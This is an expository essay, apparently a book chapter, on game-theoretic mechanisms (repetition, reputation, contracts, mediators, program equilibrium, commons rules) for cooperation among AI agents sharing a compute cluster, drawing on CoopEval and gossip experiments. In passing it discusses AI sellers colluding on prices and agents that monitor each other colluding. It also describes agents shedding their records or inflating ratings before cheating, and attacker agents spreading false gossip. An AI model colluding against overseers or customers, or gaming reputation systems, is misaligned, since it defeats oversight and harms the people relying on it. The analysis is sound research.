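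In this model, repeated price wars sustain a cartel, although economists had often taken them as evidence that it was failing. Occasional price wars among AI sellers would therefore be poor evidence that the sellers are not colluding.

A recent statistical approach keeps the punishment permanent but requires much stronger evidence first. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose their actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose each agent on the cluster may grab on one night in five, chosen by a private lottery. The others see every grab but not the lottery, so a single grab does not prove that an agent broke the agreement. Each player keeps testing whether its partner's record fits the agreed odds, and punishes forever once the evidence against the partner is strong enough.

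One simple test of this type, designed to detect an agent that grabs on two nights in five, keeps a running score that starts at 1. The test multiplies the score by 2 after each grab and by 0.75 after each quiet night. If the agent is honest and grabs on one night in five, as agreed, the score stays at 1 on average (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1), and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however long play continues. If the agent grabs twice as often as agreed, the score takes about a month to reach 20.

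Capitaine and colleagues can cap the chance of ever punishing an innocent player by using tests that run continuously, like this one. Their proof for such tests covers only players who cheat with fixed probabilities, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cheats in bursts. Their alternative is to test each block of rounds separately. This deters any pattern of cheating by sufficiently patient players, but it doesn't cap the chance of false punishment over a long enough game. Whoever sets up monitoring for a cluster may have to choose between these guarantees.

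### Enforcement among strangers

If 64 agents meet in new pairs every night, the victim of a grab may have no chance to retaliate against the culprit, but the community can still punish the culprit through *contagion* strategies. An agent following one needs to know only its own experience. It cooperates until another agent defects against it, and then defects against everyone it meets. Its partners do the same, and defection eventually comes back to the agent that began it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* traces these strategies to Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994).

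The punishment is slow. The number of defectors can at most double each night, so defection takes at least six nights to reach all 64 agents. The punishment also falls on everybody. One misread log could start the same collapse as a deliberate grab, and Kandori called such arrangements brittle.

Reputation directs punishment at the culprit, because agents that know how it has behaved can punish it even if it never harmed them. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proved that this can work however the players are matched. In their scheme, an agent that breaks the rules loses its good standing. To regain it, the agent must hold back the next night while its partner, if in good standing, grabs. For the payoffs on the cluster, a defector gains 1 tonight and loses 2 tomorrow, so the scheme works when δ is at least one half. The threshold is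 the same for two agents that always meet each other, except that δ is now the chance of another round with anyone.

The scheme depends on an accurate record of who is in good standing, and a list of past actions is not enough. Suppose Nadia's agent grabs from Omar's on Monday, and on Tuesday Rosa's agent grabs from Nadia's, as the rules require. On Wednesday Viktor's agent meets Rosa's. If Viktor's agent knows only that Rosa's grabbed on Tuesday, it will punish Rosa's agent for a justified punishment. Agents that expect this will be reluctant to punish anyone, and the threat that deters grabbing disappears.

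Viktor's agent therefore needs to know whether Nadia's agent was in bad standing on Tuesday, which depends on what happened on Monday. Milgrom and colleagues cite a result of Kandori's that players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need at least two rounds of each partner's history to sustain honest play. If someone updates each agent's standing every night by a fixed rule, Viktor's agent can read a one-word label instead of that history.

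### A judge with no power to punish

Somebody has to keep such labels, find out who cheated and persuade victims to report it. Milgrom and colleagues modelled how the private commercial judges of medieval Europe, known as the law merchant, could have done this without a state to enforce their rulings. No two traders in the model ever meet twice, and none can observe what happened in other people's trades. Without a judge, everyone cheats. With one, each round goes as follows:

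1. Each trader may pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, which means that they play a Prisoner's Dilemma.
3. A trader that paid for the query may complain to the judge, at a cost C.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages J.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal permanently.

A trader with a clean record makes the query. It then deals honestly if its partner has also made the query and both records are clean. Otherwise it cheats, which amounts to refusing to trade. Victims complain, and traders who cheated pay what they owe.

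To see when this is an equilibrium, measure the cluster's payoffs from the level of mutual grabbing, so that honest dealing is worth 1 a round and cheating an honest partner is worth 2. Paying the damages must cost less than losing all future trade, which is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The damages must also be at least 1, or cheating and then paying would be profitable, and at least C, or victims would not bother to complain. If no value is lost when money changes hands, the conditions are

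(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of 1 and C.

With Q = 0.2, C = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, any award between 1 and 3.2 works. An award of 5 would fail because a cheat would rather leave the market than pay it. Victims would then gain nothing by complaining, so the judge would never hear about the cheating. With these payoffs the system needs a δ of at least 0.56, or 0.5 if queries are free. It can also work when the temptation to cheat is much stronger. In one of the paper's examples, the system works at δ = 0.9 even though cheating earns seven times as much as honest dealing, a complaint costs three rounds' profit and half of any payment is lost in transfer.

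The design works because only traders who made a query may complain. Checking a partner's record mainly protects other people, by making cheating less profitable, so a self-interested trader would normally skip it. Under this rule, a trader that skips the check loses its right to a hearing, and its partner cheats it. The judge needs to store only unpaid judgments, and refusing to deal with a debtor does not add one to a trader's record. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the only running cost is the query fee. The scheduler of a shared cluster, or a registry in a market for AI agents, could do the same job without the power to seize property.

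Milgrom and colleagues also consider a corrupt judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays a bribe. If traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever, they refuse and stay away that round, and the judge only loses a fee. It is harder to stop guilty traders from bribing the judge to hide their debts, and that problem remains open in the paper.

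The history is also disputed. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) survey the evidence, including evidence from the Champagne fairs that inspired the model, and conclude that private institutions did not successfully replace public authorities. The medieval case is therefore weak evidence that record-keeping alone would be enough in practice, though the model's algebra doesn't depend on the history.

### What reputation requires of an AI system

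A judge's record affects conduct only if a cheat cannot return under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in 2001 for people using online pseudonyms. If new names are free and strangers treat newcomers well, an agent on the cluster can grab every night, change its name every morning and earn 3 a night. The community can prevent this by imposing dues on newcomers, for example by requiring each to hold back on its first night while its partner grabs. An agent that grabs and changes its name then gains 1 that night but loses 2 the next, which deters it if δ is at least one half. Honest newcomers also lose 2, while their partners gain only 1. Still, Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free, no equilibrium does better than one with dues.

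According to *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), changing names is only one way for an AI agent to escape its record. An operator can replace any part of an agent (its model weights, prompt, stored memory, tools or the software that connects them) while keeping its name and rating. Someone can also copy a trusted agent's behaviour and sell the copy under a different name. An agent can earn a high rating by completing thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, then use that rating to cheat on one large job.

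Past conduct is also a poor guide if behaviour changes. A provider may update a model without notice, and successive versions can differ greatly in how much they cooperate. Hu and colleagues add that an agent with fixed weights does not learn from punishment as a person does, and that losses do not hurt it. They conclude that reputation is the wrong tool for such agents, and that designers should rely on limits set in advance and on continuous monitoring.

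The point about punishment seems too strong. The derivations above require only that whoever decides how the agent behaves loses something when its record gets worse, not that any player suffers. If Nadia chooses her agent's model and instructions, and she loses time on the cluster when its record is bad, she has a reason to choose an agent that holds back, whatever the agent feels or remembers. Reputation can therefore attach to the operator, as it does to a company whose staff come and go.

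Hu and colleagues accept that this works today, when most agents have identifiable operators. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened, and some agents that hold their own digital wallets may have no operator at all. This objection matters little on a research cluster where every account belongs to a named person, but much more in an open market. Changed parts are also still a problem, since a reliable operator may install an unreliable model. As one remedy, they discuss tying the record cryptographically to the agent's exact configuration and resetting it whenever anything changes. But a record that restarted after every small edit to a prompt would never grow long enough to be useful.

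Even a valuable reputation may not keep an agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can, each period, either serve its clients for a fee or take part of what they have entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which increases both the amount it could steal and what it would lose by stealing.

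In the paper's baseline case, the agent could steal 70 per cent of the money it handles, and its fee is 6 per cent. When reputation changes slowly, an extra unit of business adds 0.7 to what the agent can steal today. If the agent values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's, the same unit adds 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 to what it can earn honestly over time, so a better reputation makes stealing more tempting. At 95 per cent, the unit adds 1.2 in honest income, so a better reputation makes the agent more trustworthy. Whether it cheats also depends on how much a fresh start costs and how quickly it can rebuild its business.

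A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can make cheating less profitable than honest work. In the case where temptation grows as reputation improves, suppose that locking up money costs the agent 2 per cent of the deposit each period. A deposit of more than an eighth of the money the agent handles would then make temptation fall as reputation improves. Deposits also make honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues warn that a deposit could be self-defeating if it cost the agent more than it earns in fees.

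Deposits also work when agents have no lasting identity and won't meet again. On the cluster, an agent that risks losing a deposit D with probability *q* has no reason to grab, even in a one-shot game, if *q*D is at least 1. If the log detects one grab in four, D must be at least 4, which is the value of forty finished jobs. Someone still has to decide fairly when an agent forfeits its deposit, and each false alarm now takes money from an honest user.

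### Gossip among language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can build reputations without a central record. In each round of their main game, a donor could pay 1 to give its partner 5. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and no pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. Agents were prompted to maximise their own long-term reward. In the gossip version, after the donor's decision, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

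The researchers told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely and varied how much future rewards counted. Helping costs 1 now and can bring 5 in the next round, so in theory gossip can sustain it when the discount factor is at least 0.2. The table gives the percentage of occasions on which donors helped, for seven of the eight models:

| | No gossip, 0.99 | Gossip, 0.99 | Gossip, 0.5 | Gossip, 0.1 |
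|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 |

The eighth, LLaMA 4 Maverick, went from 0 per cent without gossip to 94 per cent with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behaved much as the theory predicts, helping when a good reputation was valuable and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o Mini helped every time even at 0.1, where a self-interested agent should not, so its high score with gossip is little evidence of whether it understood the value of a reputation.

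Gossip also worked despite some dishonesty. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that praised each other, spread false complaints about everyone else and never helped. The ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience, so with most models they still earned more than the attackers.

Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation when nobody had told the agents what the digits meant. Several models did worse than with full messages even after the researchers explained that 1 was good and 0 bad. Part of the reason may be that a single digit, unlike a sentence, cannot explain why a donor refused to help, although the experiment did not test for justified refusals separately.

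All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and each agent acted as donor only four times in a run of the main game. Each agent also kept the same name and underlying model throughout. The results show that some models can use reputation when identities last, but not how well gossip would work among agents that can change their names or underlying models.

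## Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other

Repetition and reputation can support cooperation only if someone can respond in a later round to what an agent does now. Two agents that meet only once can still cooperate if something binds them before they act, such as a contract that moves payoffs between them or a mediator that acts for both. Software agents have another option, because one program can read another's code before choosing.

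### A payment from the defector to the cooperator

Suppose that Nadia's and Omar's agents sign a contract under which an agent that grabs alone pays 2 to the one that held back. A lone grabber then ends with 3 − 2 = 1 and its partner with 0 + 2 = 2:

| | Omar's agent holds back | Omar's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent holds back | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Nadia's agent grabs | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding back now earns 2 and grabbing earns 1, whatever the other agent does. Holding back is therefore strictly dominant, and neither agent has to trust the other or predict its choice. If both hold back, no payment changes hands.

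A smaller payment, *x*, can also work. Against an agent that holds back, holding back earns 2 and grabbing earns 3 − *x*. Against an agent that grabs, holding back earns *x* and grabbing earns 1. Holding back is better in both cases if *x* is above 1. For other payoffs, *x* must exceed both T − R, the gain from grabbing when the other agent holds back, and P − S, the loss from holding back when the other agent grabs. At exactly 1 the agents are indifferent and all four outcomes are equilibria, so if payments come in whole numbers, the smallest that works is 2.

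In the public goods game, the contract can require each player that keeps its unit to pay *x*, split among the others. A player gains 1 − *r*/N by keeping its unit, so contributing is dominant if *x* is larger than this. With *r* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 in a group of three and 0.91 in a group of sixteen, and it never exceeds the value of the unit. Under this contract, even a large group needs no trust among its members, whereas it would need a great deal under grim trigger.

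Someone still has to detect grabs and collect the payments. If the cluster's log records only one grab in four, the payment must be larger than the 3 a lone grabber earns, so the agents would have to leave deposits in advance. False alarms do less damage than under grim trigger, because a mistaken payment goes to the other agent and the pair loses nothing overall. If the log flags a guilty agent with probability *q* and an innocent one with probability *f*, the payment *x* must exceed 1/(*q* − *f*), or about 1.18 when *q* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05.

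The contract also assumes that one agent can transfer value to another, which Tewolde and colleagues note is often impossible. Extra tokens tomorrow are of little use to Nadia if her deadline is tonight. Suppose a payment is worth half as much to the user who receives it as to the one who makes it. A payment of 1.5 still deters a grab against a cooperator, but it gives the victim of a grab only 0.75, less than the 1 it would have had by grabbing too. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each agent does better to cooperate only if it is confident enough that the other will.

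### Who writes the terms

Agents that can each make binding promises on their own may not arrive at a good contract. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies players who simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each possible outcome, and then play the game. In one of its examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma with T, R, P and S equal to 4, 2, 0 and −1, each player could promise to pay 2 if the other cooperates, and both would then be willing to cooperate.

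But a player that expects this promise can do better by changing its own. It can offer to pay its partner slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation, whether the partner's or its own. The partner then cooperates even if the player defects, because the payment exceeds the 1 it loses by cooperating with a defector. The player now prefers to defect, because cooperating would mean paying its partner more. It ends with almost 3 instead of 2. Either player can do this, and no outcome gives both of them 3, so every equilibrium of this example is inefficient.

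Whether promises fail depends on the payoffs. A player that defects while paying its partner just enough to cooperate ends with about T − (P − S). In the example above, that is 3, which is more than the reward R of 2. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is still 3, but R is also 3. Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can support cooperation when this amount is no more than R. The cluster's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also just meet this condition. Tewolde and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that one-sided promises cannot achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

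Cooperation is easier to support with three or more players, because a player can bind itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it defects. With only two players, the other player could cancel that promise by offering to pay the same sum back. In a group of three, a player that tried this would have to refund both payments after receiving only one. An outsider with no stake in the game can serve as the third player by holding deposits, and whoever runs the cluster could do this.

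Agents can also limit how fast promises build up. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), players add small, capped promises over several rounds, and each further round requires everyone's agreement. In one example, a joint project is worth 10 to the first player and −3 to the second. Each gets 0 if both decline and −2 if only one joins. The first player promises to pay 1 more in each of six rounds, until the project is worth 4 to the first player and 3 to the second. If either departs from this plan, they stop and both decline. The cap keeps the threat to decline credible, because no single new promise is large enough to make joining alone worthwhile.

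### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it, and announces in advance what it will do. Suppose the cluster's scheduler offers to hold back for both agents if both delegate, and to grab for an agent that delegates alone. Nadia's agent then faces these payoffs:

| | Omar's agent holds back | Omar's agent grabs | Omar's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent holds back | 2 | 0 | 0 |
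| Nadia's agent grabs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Nadia's agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating earns as much as grabbing if Omar's agent acts for itself, and more if Omar's agent delegates, so delegating weakly dominates grabbing. Both agents grabbing is still an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone gets the same 1. But delegating has the higher expected payoff if there is any chance that the other agent will delegate too.

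This arrangement needs no payments. The scheduler only has to control the jobs of the agents that delegate to it and count how many do.

If the scheduler also held back for an agent that delegated alone, the other agent could grab and earn 3, and grabbing would be dominant again. The same problem arises in the three-player public goods game. If the mediator contributes when only two players delegate, those two get 1 each and the third gets 2, which is more than the 1.5 it would get by delegating too. The mediator must therefore contribute only if all three delegate, so a single refusal ends cooperation for everyone.

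### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit computer programs that can read each other's text before acting. In one of his examples, which is close to a shared deployment, two programmers each decide whether to let others use their disk space. Each can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects.

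With the cluster's payoffs, two users who both submit this program get 2 each. If Omar submits anything else, the texts differ, Nadia's program defects and Omar gets at most 1. Neither user gains by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which is called a program equilibrium. The agents can therefore cooperate in a single round, as they can with policies that respond to a similarity score. Tennenholtz also proves a counterpart of the folk theorem for one-shot games, in which a program that detects a deviation punishes it at once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces the identical-copy program to papers from 1984 and 1988.

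The arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Two developers who wrote the same rule in slightly different code would not benefit from it.

Later programs respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If the other program cooperates with probability *y*, this one cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*y*. On the cluster, raising *y* from 0 to 1 directly lowers the other user's payoff by 1 but adds 2(1 − ε) through this program's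 response, so full cooperation is a best reply if 1 − ε is at least one half. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and 1 − ε plays the same role here as δ in repeated play. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this kind treat any two programs that act the same in the same way, so adding a comment to the source code doesn't affect cooperation.

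*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes another approach, in which programs use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. They cooperate with partners whose code differs from theirs but never with a defector. A simple version cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two copies of this program meet, the rule looks circular, since each copy seems to need the other's decision first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both cooperate. The 2016 paper extends the argument to programs that can search only for proofs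 of limited length.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. Two copies of a program that defects only if it can prove that the other will defect can prove that they will both defect, and so they do, even though this rule sounds more generous. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, conclude from such surprises that even full access to each other's code doesn't make outcomes easy to foresee.

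Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than submit one that also defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this theory in the proof language Lean and extended it to programs with only partial information about what the other will do. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information about the other program led to more cooperation. They regard this as a possible danger, since developers may rely on AI agents to check one another, and cooperation between those agents would be collusion.

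Language models can read simple strategic code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the class names masked, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced every name in the code.

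If an agent reads its partner's program correctly with probability *a* and cooperates only when it expects cooperation, the partner should cooperate when *a* is above three quarters. This is the same threshold as for agents that tend to choose alike. The best scores exceed it, but the test did not include programs written to fool a reader. In a separate experiment, agents running Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other over several rounds, and those told to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents.

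Another agent cannot easily read a language model's weights as a program. So to use these methods on a cluster, an agent would have to leave its decision to a short script, and someone would have to guarantee that the script it shows the other agents is the one that runs.

### How six models used the mechanisms

The CoopEval benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues compares contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using the same models and games for each. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma with the cluster's payoffs, the three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money in the other's business and the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does.

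The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They ran every combination of models three times, and each model made 8,586 decisions. They did not name the games in the prompts, and they told each agent to maximise its own total points.

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always, and in most cases every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Two of the defecting models were not reasoning models, so defection does not require step-by-step reasoning. Given the instruction, defection is the correct answer in a one-shot dilemma. The result therefore shows that recent models can find the dominant action, but it does not show how they would act for a principal who also cared about other people.

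In the repeated games, the probability of another round was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. The reputation games used the same settings, but agents changed partners every round. In the basic version, an agent saw its partner's past play, and in the extended version it also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners. In the mediation and contract games, each agent proposed terms, all agents voted, and the proposal with the most approvals won. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract games, whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

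The table below shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column gives the average after selection for higher-earning models.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
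| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These differences are striking because the mechanisms are equally capable in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a one-shot equilibrium, mediation and contracts can each produce that outcome in equilibrium. So can repetition and extended reputation if δ is high enough, and 0.8 is enough for these games. In each proof, as in grim trigger, the players follow a plan and return to the one-shot equilibrium if anyone departs from it or the right terms fail to pass. For basic reputation, the researchers prove a weaker result, in which the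 players might not want to carry out this threat if someone did depart from the plan.

The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Universal defection, with every agent rejecting any contract, is also an equilibrium. In the repeated game, each agent has to work out a conditional strategy and depend on its partner using a compatible one. With contracts, one agent needs to find good terms and the others need to recognise them, after which cooperation may be the action with the highest payoff. This difference probably explains much of the gap.

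The proposed contracts and mediators were usually good enough to support cooperation. A contract that makes a defector pay the other player 2 reproduces the contract table above, because the two payments cancel if both defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, as did 94 per cent in the public goods game. For most models, the rate in the trust game was only 50 to 67 per cent. Mediators that made joint delegation an equilibrium accounted for 80 to 89 per cent of proposals in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and trust game, but their share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

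Reputation failed for less obvious reasons. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Extra information about earlier partners made outcomes worse, although in theory it helps agents tell justified punishment from ordinary defection. A longer future did not help either. With basic reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9.

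The models also differed a good deal from one another. Their average payoffs on the same scale were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Basic reputation | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
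| Extended reputation | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

With contracts, a player can score above 1 by collecting payments from the others, which the Gemini models did well. Claude scored low mainly because of the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. This average varied widely between runs, but it shows that an agent can lose by signing a contract. GPT-4o did badly with mediators partly because it sometimes worked out that delegating was the dominant action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

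To study selection, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models with higher payoffs increased their share. With no mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative models, and average payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the models that failed to use the mechanism, and nearly the whole population cooperated. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest by the end.

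This is encouraging if users switch to whichever agent earns them most, because the pressure that destroys unprotected cooperation can strengthen it once a mechanism is in place. However, the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models. Tewolde and colleagues leave it to future work to test agents designed to exploit the voting or the contract terms.

The ranking of the mechanisms may not carry over to other games either. In a stag hunt run as a check, where full cooperation gives a payoff of 5, the average payoff was 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.96 with basic reputation and only 4.33 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had particular trouble with contracts. A payment scheme may be an unnecessary complication when agents mainly need to reassure each other.

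Binding agreements can also make it easier to exploit people outside them. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two competing firms can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that a public promise to match competitors' prices can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. In CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, the simulated sellers that remained after selection charged the top price of $5 under repetition, mediation and contracts.

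## Rules and sanctions for a common pool

A contract binds only the agents that sign it. Whoever runs a common pool, a resource that many can use and that each use reduces for the others, can instead set a limit for every user and fine those who exceed it. If exceeding the limit gains an agent *g*, the log detects it with probability *q* and the fine is F, a self-interested agent keeps to the limit when

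*q*F > *g*.

Suppose an agent gains 2 by overusing the pool, and the log detects one case in ten. The fine must then be above 20 to deter overuse, since a fine of 19 would still leave the agent 0.1 ahead on average. The agent must also have that much to lose. If it can forfeit at most 8, no fine will deter it unless the log detects more than one case in four.

With a false-alarm rate of *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)F > *g*, as it does for payments under a contract. If *f* is 2 per cent, the fine must be above 25, and an honest agent loses about 0.5 a night to mistaken fines. Raising the detection rate to 50 per cent with the same *f* lowers the required fine to about 4.2 and the honest agent's loss to 0.08. Improving detection is therefore fairer to honest users than raising fines. Fines are unnecessary where a scheduler can refuse requests above the limit.

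### Who pays for enforcement

Somebody has to read the log and impose the fines. Suppose ten agents share a pool, and a nightly inspection takes 3 units of effort but prevents overuse that would lose each agent 1 unit. The inspection saves the group 10 units, but an agent that does it alone ends up 2 units worse off, so each would rather leave it to another. Enforcement is itself a public good, and economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing agents that fail to punish runs into the same problem, because some agent must carry out that punishment too.

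The users could instead each pay 0.3 towards a monitor. Collecting the payment is easier than policing the pool, because a missing payment is easy to see. But the way they pay the monitor affects how much overuse remains. Suppose the monitor watches one agent and earns 10 for every case of overuse it finds. Each inspection costs it 1 and always detects any overuse. If the agent never overused the pool, the monitor would stop inspecting, and the agent would then start overusing it. In equilibrium the agent overuses the pool on 10 per cent of nights, so the monitor's expected earnings from an inspection equal its cost. With a fine of 20, the monitor inspects on 10 per cent of nights. Doubling the fine halves the inspections but does not change the rate of overuse.

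Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports a related result from a model of farmers who may steal irrigation water. The model has several equilibria, and in some of them monitoring doesn't help or even does harm. Theft stays under control only if monitors earn enough from finding thieves to make monitoring worthwhile. But a monitor paid for what it finds has an incentive to let some overuse continue. Paying it for looking, whatever it finds, removes that incentive, but then someone must check that it looks. The medieval law merchant in the earlier model dealt with a similar problem by refusing to hear cases from traders who had skipped the check on their partners.

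### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, apply Hardin's tragedy of the commons to agents that share a pool of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its task, and the credits run out well before the daily reset. They argue that voluntary restraint fails because an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to those whose agents don't. They propose shared rules that enforce a limit through prices, quotas or rationing.

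Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and water, accepted that Hardin's outcome occurs under open access, where anyone may enter, users cannot talk or build trust, and nobody makes rules. She thought ocean fisheries and the atmosphere came closest. But many pastures and irrigation canals belong to a definite group who know one another and can change how they share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this distinction to pooled data, model weights and compute, and concludes that private ownership and top-down control are not the only options.

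One of Ostrom's examples is a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. The systems that farmers governed themselves were in better condition, delivered more water and produced better harvests than government systems, even though the government systems had more advanced engineering. The comparison controlled for terrain and size, but it was not a randomized experiment. Ostrom did not expect every group to succeed. Users will create rules only if enough of them expect the benefits to justify the effort of negotiating, adapting to and monitoring the rules. The users who prevail may also choose rules that favour themselves at the others' expense.

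Her eight design principles describe what long-lasting institutions of this kind tend to have in common. Fragile ones satisfy only some of them, and failed ones very few. A group of AI agents could satisfy several with little trouble:

1. **Clear boundaries.** The rules define the resource and who may use it. A cluster with named accounts meets this condition. A public service that gives every new account a free allowance does not, because one user can open a hundred accounts.

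2. **Fair and suitable rules.** Users benefit roughly in proportion to what they contribute, and limits suit local conditions. A scheduler can recalculate shares every minute and relax them on a quiet night, though people still have to agree on what counts as a contribution.

3. **A say in the rules.** Most of those affected can take part in changing them. Agents can propose terms and vote, as they did in CoopEval, but the rules mainly affect their principals. One vote per agent would also give the most power to whoever runs the most agents.

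4. **Accountable monitors.** The monitors are users or answer to them. Software can count tokens cheaply and accurately. A commercial provider that meters its own service may not answer to its users, however, unless they can inspect the records.

5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations. This requires lasting identities, since an agent that can return under a new name is always a first offender.

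6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Agents can exchange complaints and evidence in seconds. Reid and colleagues expect disputes over valuable commitments to move at human speed, which may be too slow for a budget that runs out overnight.

7. **Freedom to organise.** Outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules. For AI agents this depends on their principals, the owner of the resource and the law. The law has good reason to refuse if the group consists of sellers who would use monitoring and fines to keep prices high.

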